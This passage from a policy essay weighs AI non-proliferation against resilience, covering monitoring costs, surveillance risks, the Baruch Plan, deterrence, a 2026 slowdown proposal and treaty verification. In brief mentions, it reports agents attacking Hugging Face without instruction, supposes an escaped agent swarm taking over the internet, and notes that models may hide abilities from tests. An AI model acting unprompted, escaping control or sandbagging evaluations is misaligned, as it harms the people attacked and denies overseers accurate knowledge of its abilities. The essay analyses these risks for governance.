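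Governments have not paid for resilience because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can act alone to restrict an AI company. This weakens their case for resilience, because a government that cannot organise its defences will not have them ready when the capability spreads.

Supporters and critics of non-proliferation disagree less than their slogans suggest. Toner finds that many supporters, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two. Her own list of defences, like Kapoor and Narayanan's, includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, which restricts access to a dangerous material. All three object mainly to restricting access to AI models and relying on that restriction for long.

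### When a few months matter

One objection to the case for resilience is that attackers adapt faster than the institutions they attack. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagrees in the same article, arguing that a system that stops one attack can stop millions of others. However, someone still has to install that system in each hospital.

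A simple model shows where delay does most good. Suppose that defenders start work when a capability first appears and protect an equal share of possible targets each month, until everyone is safe after D years. A restriction keeps the capability from attackers for the first L years. After that, attackers would cause one disaster a year on average if nobody were protected, and proportionally fewer as protection spreads. If L is less than D, the chance of at least one disaster is:

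1 − e^(−(D − L)² / 2D)

| Time needed to protect everyone | Chance of disaster with no delay | With a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | 0% |
| 6 months | 22% | 0% |
| 1 year | 39% | 12% |
| 2 years | 63% | 43% |
| 10 years | 99% | 99% |
| No defence exists | 100% | 100% |

The delay helps most when people already know how to defend themselves but need about a year to do it. Even three months, roughly the general lag of open-weight models in December, would cut the 39% to about 25%, so "a few months" can be worth having. If no defence exists, the delay only postpones the disaster, unless somebody invents a defence in the meantime. Defenders gain nothing from the delay if they don't start until attackers have the capability.

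The bottom row gives the strongest argument for a lasting restriction. Pilz and colleagues think that governments may have to limit the spread of capabilities that heavily favour attackers, and should prepare the means early. But Toner's point about falling costs applies to these capabilities too, so a lasting restriction would probably have to cover something other than the AI model, such as the materials an attacker needs.

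Software patching is a well-understood defence, but people install patches slowly. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that disclosures of software flaws rose sharply after Anthropic introduced Mythos. The rise suggests that defenders used the time to search for flaws. But a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned patches for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. A delay therefore has to last until users have installed the patches, and maintainers should keep the time between publishing a patch and delivering it as short as they can. Defenders will also need a new delay with each generation of models that finds flaws the last one missed.

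Medical protection takes longer to build up but doesn't become obsolete with every new AI model. Suppose a country wants reusable masks for 10 million essential workers, and its factories can make a million a month. Making them all would take ten months, so a three-month delay would give the country time to equip only 30% of the workers, even if the government ordered the masks on the first day. But the government can order masks, unlike vaccines, before anyone knows which pathogen an attacker will use. Toner suggests investing in drugs that work against many viruses and in factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine, which would shorten the time people have to rely on masks.

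## What enforcement needs at home and abroad

A restriction gains time only while somebody enforces it. In Toner's analogy, inspectors begin by watching uranium plants and end up watching everyone with a large plot of land. A government that tried to keep an AI capability out of private hands would likewise have to watch more people as the capability got cheaper. It would also need other governments to enforce the same restriction, because a model that is illegal in one country can be free to download from another.

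### Why monitoring grows as tools shrink

Suppose twenty organisations own enough computing power to train a model with some dangerous ability. Suppose also that ten times as many own at least a tenth of that amount, a hundred times as many own at least a hundredth, and so on. If the computing power needed falls tenfold each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the number of owners to watch grows quickly:

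| Years since the first such model | Owners to watch | What watching them involves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Visits to the largest data centres |
| 2 | 2,000 | Visits to companies and universities |
| 4 | 200,000 | Sales records for small clusters of chips |
| 6 | 20 million | Knowing what people run on their own computers |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects roughly 1,300 nuclear sites and other locations, so within two years the list would be too long for an operation of that size. The pattern of ownership is only an assumption, and slower progress would spread the same growth over more years. If somebody has already published the weights, people only have to run the model, so enforcement starts near the bottom row.

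Monitoring also becomes more intrusive if it has to cover 20 million home computers instead of 20 data centres, because it means searching people who have given no reason for suspicion. Inspecting data centres resembles inspecting banks or power stations, and few people would call it surveillance.

### Bostrom's surveillance system

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom imagines how far enforcement might have to go if one person could destroy a city. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that constantly upload encrypted video and sound. Software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can question the wearer, ask for a better view or send the police.

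Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. The total would have been about $1.1 trillion a year in 2019. His percentage is right if output is adjusted for price differences between countries, and slightly low at market exchange rates. The $140 is a price the technology might reach, not an estimate of its cost when he wrote. He thinks the savings from ordinary crime prevention could plausibly pay for the system at that price.

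He does not recommend building it. He chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government might use such a system, and he warns that merely having it ready creates a risk that somebody will switch it on for other purposes. To reduce that risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone sees the data. He also treats its protection as one consideration to weigh against others, including the chance that it would entrench a tyranny.

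False alarms would be a burden, but probably a manageable one. If the software wrongly flagged each of eight billion people once a month, officers would face about 260 million false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 5.5 million people working eight-hour shifts, which the world could afford. A more basic limitation is that the tags film what people do with their hands. They might catch somebody growing a pathogen, but somebody using an AI model to hack into a hospital's computers looks like anyone else at a keyboard. To catch that person, the system would have to monitor everyone's computers as well.

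Suleyman's proposal is less extreme. He accepts "real censorship", which would stop people from publishing dangerous material instead of watching everything they do. He concedes, in a passage that P2P Foundation reproduces, that others will sometimes see this, "perhaps rightly", as American hegemony and Western arrogance. Censorship works best before publication, when a government can deal with one developer. Afterwards, officials looking for copies of a model would have to search private computers and encrypted messages, which makes his proposal harder to distinguish from the more extreme one.

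### Whether a liberal state could enforce this and stay liberal

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) offers a way to test such proposals. It describes a corridor in which a strong state and a strong society check each other, and calls a state inside it a Shackled Leviathan. To stay there, state and society must keep gaining strength together, which the book calls the Red Queen effect. By this account, a state can take on new enforcement powers and remain free if citizens also become better able to see and resist what it does.

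American telephone surveillance shows that this can work, but slowly. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' calls in bulk. A secret court approved the programme from 2006, and the public learned of it only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents to journalists. A federal oversight board then found no case where the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it, and Congress ended bulk collection the next month.

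So American society caught up with the state, but only after more than a decade and a leak by someone with access to the files, which the government treated as a crime. In a 2026 essay on competition with China, Anthropic warns of automated repression by authoritarian governments, but a democracy that automated its monitoring would also employ fewer people who might object to it or tell a newspaper.

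The corridor test favours restrictions on organisations over restrictions on individuals. A chip exporter or a DNA supplier has lawyers, knows when officials have inspected it and can complain in public, as Anthropic did in June. A person may never find out that the police have searched their computer remotely. A liberal state could therefore probably enforce rules on a few thousand companies and laboratories without leaving the corridor. Monitoring 20 million homes would be far more dangerous, even under a well-meaning government, because its successor would inherit the system.

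### Who gains from gatekeeping

A different drawback of restrictions on organisations is that they tend to protect companies already in the market. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in AI development. Alex Krasodomski (2026) wrote in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, an article for the London policy institute Chatham House, that the warning deserved attention but should not become "cover for entrenching US labs".

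Compliance costs can favour large companies even when nobody acts in bad faith. If testing, security and legal advice cost $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends all of it. Regulators also tend to consult the companies they know. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

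A government can limit this problem by exempting small developers whose models fall below a capability threshold. But the exemption has to exclude dangerous models, so a small company that builds one would still face the full cost. Public money for testing would help such a company more than an exemption.

### Safeguards on the enforcers

Narrow scope does the most to keep enforcement tolerable. A rule about the genetic sequences of a few dozen pathogens affects few people and gives officials little excuse to look at anything else. Many more people would be affected by a rule about any AI model useful for hacking, because it would cover most good programming assistants.

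When criteria are published, companies know what they must do and outsiders can notice favouritism. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises a shift in American policy towards "ad hoc government control". It cites reports that the voluntary review period in Trump's June order was cut from 90 days to 30 after lobbying. Three days after the order, a separate directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products. The framework for reviewing new models is still unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials hold companies that quarrel with them to the same standard as others.

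Courts help if they hear both sides. The secret court that approved the NSA's programme normally heard only from the government, and it renewed its approval for years. The appeals court that ruled against the programme heard from civil liberties groups as well. A judge reviewing an AI restriction would also need technical advisers who work for neither the company nor the agency.

Expiry dates have a mixed record. The law behind the telephone programme was due to lapse on 1 June 2015, which forced Congress to vote when public anger was high. But Congress renewed another surveillance power, Section 702, in 2012, 2018 and 2024, despite repeated evidence of misuse. For AI, lawmakers could tie expiry to events as well as dates. One such event would be an open-weight model matching a restricted one, as Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 after five months. The restriction then mainly burdens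 people who obey it, and officials should have to justify keeping it.

### Why one state is not enough

All these arrangements apply only within a state's borders. Peter Khooshabeh, a cognitive scientist at the US Army's research laboratory, and Robert Underwood, an army colonel, argued in their NDU Press review that no state can contain such technologies alone. They write that states would have to cooperate, in forms ranging "from literal international government to lesser measures", all of which would reduce states' power. States would therefore have to give up some of the sovereignty that containment was meant to preserve.

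They also argue that rival governments could choose to cooperate. In their view, states compete because they see the world as states. The history of nuclear weapons partly supports this argument, but it also shows how much the terms of cooperation matter.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) traces the plan to a committee under Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state. Only a new United Nations authority would hold atomic weapons. The United States would share its secrets and hand over its bombs, and no country could build weapons or make the material for them.

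The financier Bernard Baruch added a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation, and he presented the plan in June. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first and agree on controls afterward. Each side was asking the other to give up its advantage first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later.

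The Baruch Plan strongly supports Khooshabeh and Underwood's claim that full control would require states to give up their sovereignty, since an authority that owned the dangerous nuclear plants and could punish any country would have had power over every state. But the later Non-Proliferation Treaty required much less of states and achieved far more, so the Baruch Plan's failure doesn't show that cooperation needs anything close to a world government.

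Kissinger and Allison think that calls in 2023 to pause AI or put it under a global body repeated the mistake of 1946, because they would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They write that no great power has ever forgone a technology that a feared competitor might use against it. President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons in 1969, when Kissinger was his national security adviser, is close to a counterexample, but the United States had already developed those weapons and still had nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Allison wanted the American and Chinese leaders to begin with private talks and later set up an agency like the IAEA.

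### Deterrence without an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) seeks control without asking anyone to trust a treaty. It is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* summarises its three parts:

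- **Deterrence:** states threaten to sabotage any rival's aggressive attempt to dominate through AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.
- **Non-proliferation:** governments and companies guard chips, model weights and AI systems so that rogue actors cannot get weapons from them.
- **Competitiveness:** the United States makes more AI chips at home and writes laws for AI agents.

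The non-proliferation part requires states to give up little sovereignty, because each would guard its own chips and weights for its own protection. Deterrence limits sovereignty more, because a state that threatens to hack or bomb a foreign data centre claims a right to act inside another country and accepts that others may do the same to it.

It also requires good intelligence. Suppose a government would gain G by winning a race to a decisive AI system and would lose L if rivals sabotaged the project. If rivals detect and stop such projects with probability q, trying is a bad bet only when:

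q > G / (G + L)

If a government would gain ten times as much from winning as it would lose from sabotage, rivals have to succeed more than 91% of the time to deter it. Nuclear deterrence is less demanding because a government that starts a nuclear war risks losing everything. Threatening to retaliate in other ways would increase the potential loss for AI too, but it would also make an ordinary war more likely.

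Deterrence does not directly address the threat from small groups. Nobody can sabotage a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so the strategy relies on its non-proliferation measures to deal with Suleyman's main fear.

### The slowdown proposed in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies on 12 September to slow the improvement of their models, because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the danger, because current models were finally good enough to learn from.

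His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company admits outside evaluators, who have access like an employee's and check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

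Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that AI was moving too fast. Martin describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would slow down if it were sure the others would not take advantage. Evaluators could help, because if they report a breach within a month, cheating gains a company at most a month's head start. The second step is harder, since competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law, and Amodei says it will need government support.

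Unlike an access restriction, a slowdown delays a capability for everyone, including its inventors. A slowdown that doesn't cover the followers can shorten the time defenders have before a capability spreads. Open-weight models were about three months behind the leading models in December. If the leaders halved their pace and everyone else kept theirs, the gap would close in six months. In practice the followers would slow somewhat, because they learn from the leaders' models.

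This helps explain the least conciliatory part of Amodei's essay. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop smuggling and remote access. Those controls make a slowdown safer for the United States, but to China they look like a demand to accept second place. Baruch's plan had the same problem because it would have let the United States keep its bombs until every other country had submitted to inspection.

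### How governments responded

Neither government accepted the proposal. Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). But the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for a faster start on a system to manage AI's security risks, so Beijing objected more to Amodei's terms than to managing those risks.

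Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month but did not reach a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced two smaller results: a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. Some experts still thought such steps important because working groups can keep problems from escalating (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

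If a swarm of agents escaped in one country and attacked the other, a prompt warning through the incident channel could make the victim less likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. However, the channel does not restrict access to any technology. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

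Anthropic went further on its own. At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Michael Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If no other work could continue during the wait, 14 days would cut the pace of a company that otherwise finishes a model every two months by about a fifth, and 60 to 90 days would cut it by half or more.

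### The missing "we"

Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology, complain that Suleyman keeps saying what "we" must do without settling who "we" are. Sometimes he means himself and Bhaskar, and at other times AI researchers, the West or all of humanity. Suleyman admits that "there is no functional 'we' here" and says people should build one through popular movements. Mitcham and Fuchs doubt that the United States or the European Union could serve as a model for this "we", or that any existing body could detect and stop dangerous AI work around the world.

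The events of September 2026 mostly bear them out. The heads of rival companies agreed within a day, but they could bind only themselves. The US and Chinese governments, which could bind everybody else, used different names for their new dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after Trump's preferred term, and Beijing called it the AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Britain could press for common rules through its presidency of the G20 group of large economies, but Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, says it needs the support of the United States and China.

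The complaint is a weaker objection to a narrow agreement than to a general one. A dozen governments with chip factories, large data centres or DNA suppliers could achieve a good deal together without representing all of humanity.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only after a crisis. That is plausible, but governments write some of their broadest laws in a crisis. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, and the NSA later used it to justify collecting telephone records. Governments that want limits on their enforcers as well as on AI would do better to draft both sets of limits before a crisis.

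### Whether a treaty gives up sovereignty

International law offers a reply to Khooshabeh and Underwood's objection. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that Germany had to let a British steamship, the *Wimbledon*, carry arms through the Kiel Canal, as the Treaty of Versailles required. Germany argued that this infringed its sovereignty, but the court answered that a state's right to make binding agreements is an attribute of sovereignty. On this view, a government that accepts limits on AI in return for limits on its neighbours is exercising its sovereignty.

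A state's consent to a treaty means less when it has little choice. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of invasion, and a small country might accept American and Chinese rules on AI because it would otherwise lose access to chips. A right to withdraw makes consent more meaningful, but it also lets a government leave when it wants to cheat.

A treaty reduces a state's independence from other states but may increase its control at home. Britain cannot stop a criminal in Manchester from downloading a model published in Beijing, and an agreement that kept the model off the internet would give British police control they now lack. Baruch's proposed authority could have coerced states, which would have made it a superior power in Leibniz's sense, but an inspection treaty with an exit clause creates no such power. Khooshabeh and Underwood are therefore right that states lose something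 by cooperating, but they overstate the loss if they mean that the nation state cannot survive it.

### What inspectors would have to check

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a meaningful slowdown would amount to extremely complex arms control among well-resourced laboratories in several countries. Kissinger and Allison argue that verification would be difficult because AI advances in people's minds and in laboratories, where inspectors can't count it as they could count missiles. They overstate the contrast a little, because training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips, which inspectors can count.

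| What to check | Possible method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist and where | Factory records, location checks, visits | Chips that nobody declared |
| What the chips are doing | Electricity use, records of training runs | Work split among many sites |
| What a model can do | Tests before release | Models may hide abilities, and people may add new ones later |
| Who has the weights | Security audits | A thief's copy leaves the original in place |
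| Who buys dangerous DNA | Suppliers' records | States can make DNA themselves |

Declared chips are the easy part. If a country secretly uses a share f of them for forbidden training, and inspectors examine n at random, the chance that they find at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of a country's chips are in forbidden use, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. To learn what a chip has been used for, inspectors could ask for copies of the model saved during training and repeat short stretches of that training to see whether the results match. This would expose valuable secrets unless they ran the checks on the company's own machines.

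Undeclared chips are harder to find, as undeclared sites were in Iraq. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled to China. If they were all H100s, they would draw roughly 900 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and a government could hardly hide them in one place. But a cluster like the one DeepSeek used to train its V3 model would be easier to hide, because its roughly 2,000 chips would draw about 3 megawatts, less than many factories use.

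Rival powers have accepted resident inspectors before. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They mostly checked the size of what left the factories. Amodei's evaluators would see how a company trains its models, which the United States and China would be much less willing to show each other. A first agreement would probably be limited to counting chips and watching large data centres, leaving each government to check its own smaller users.
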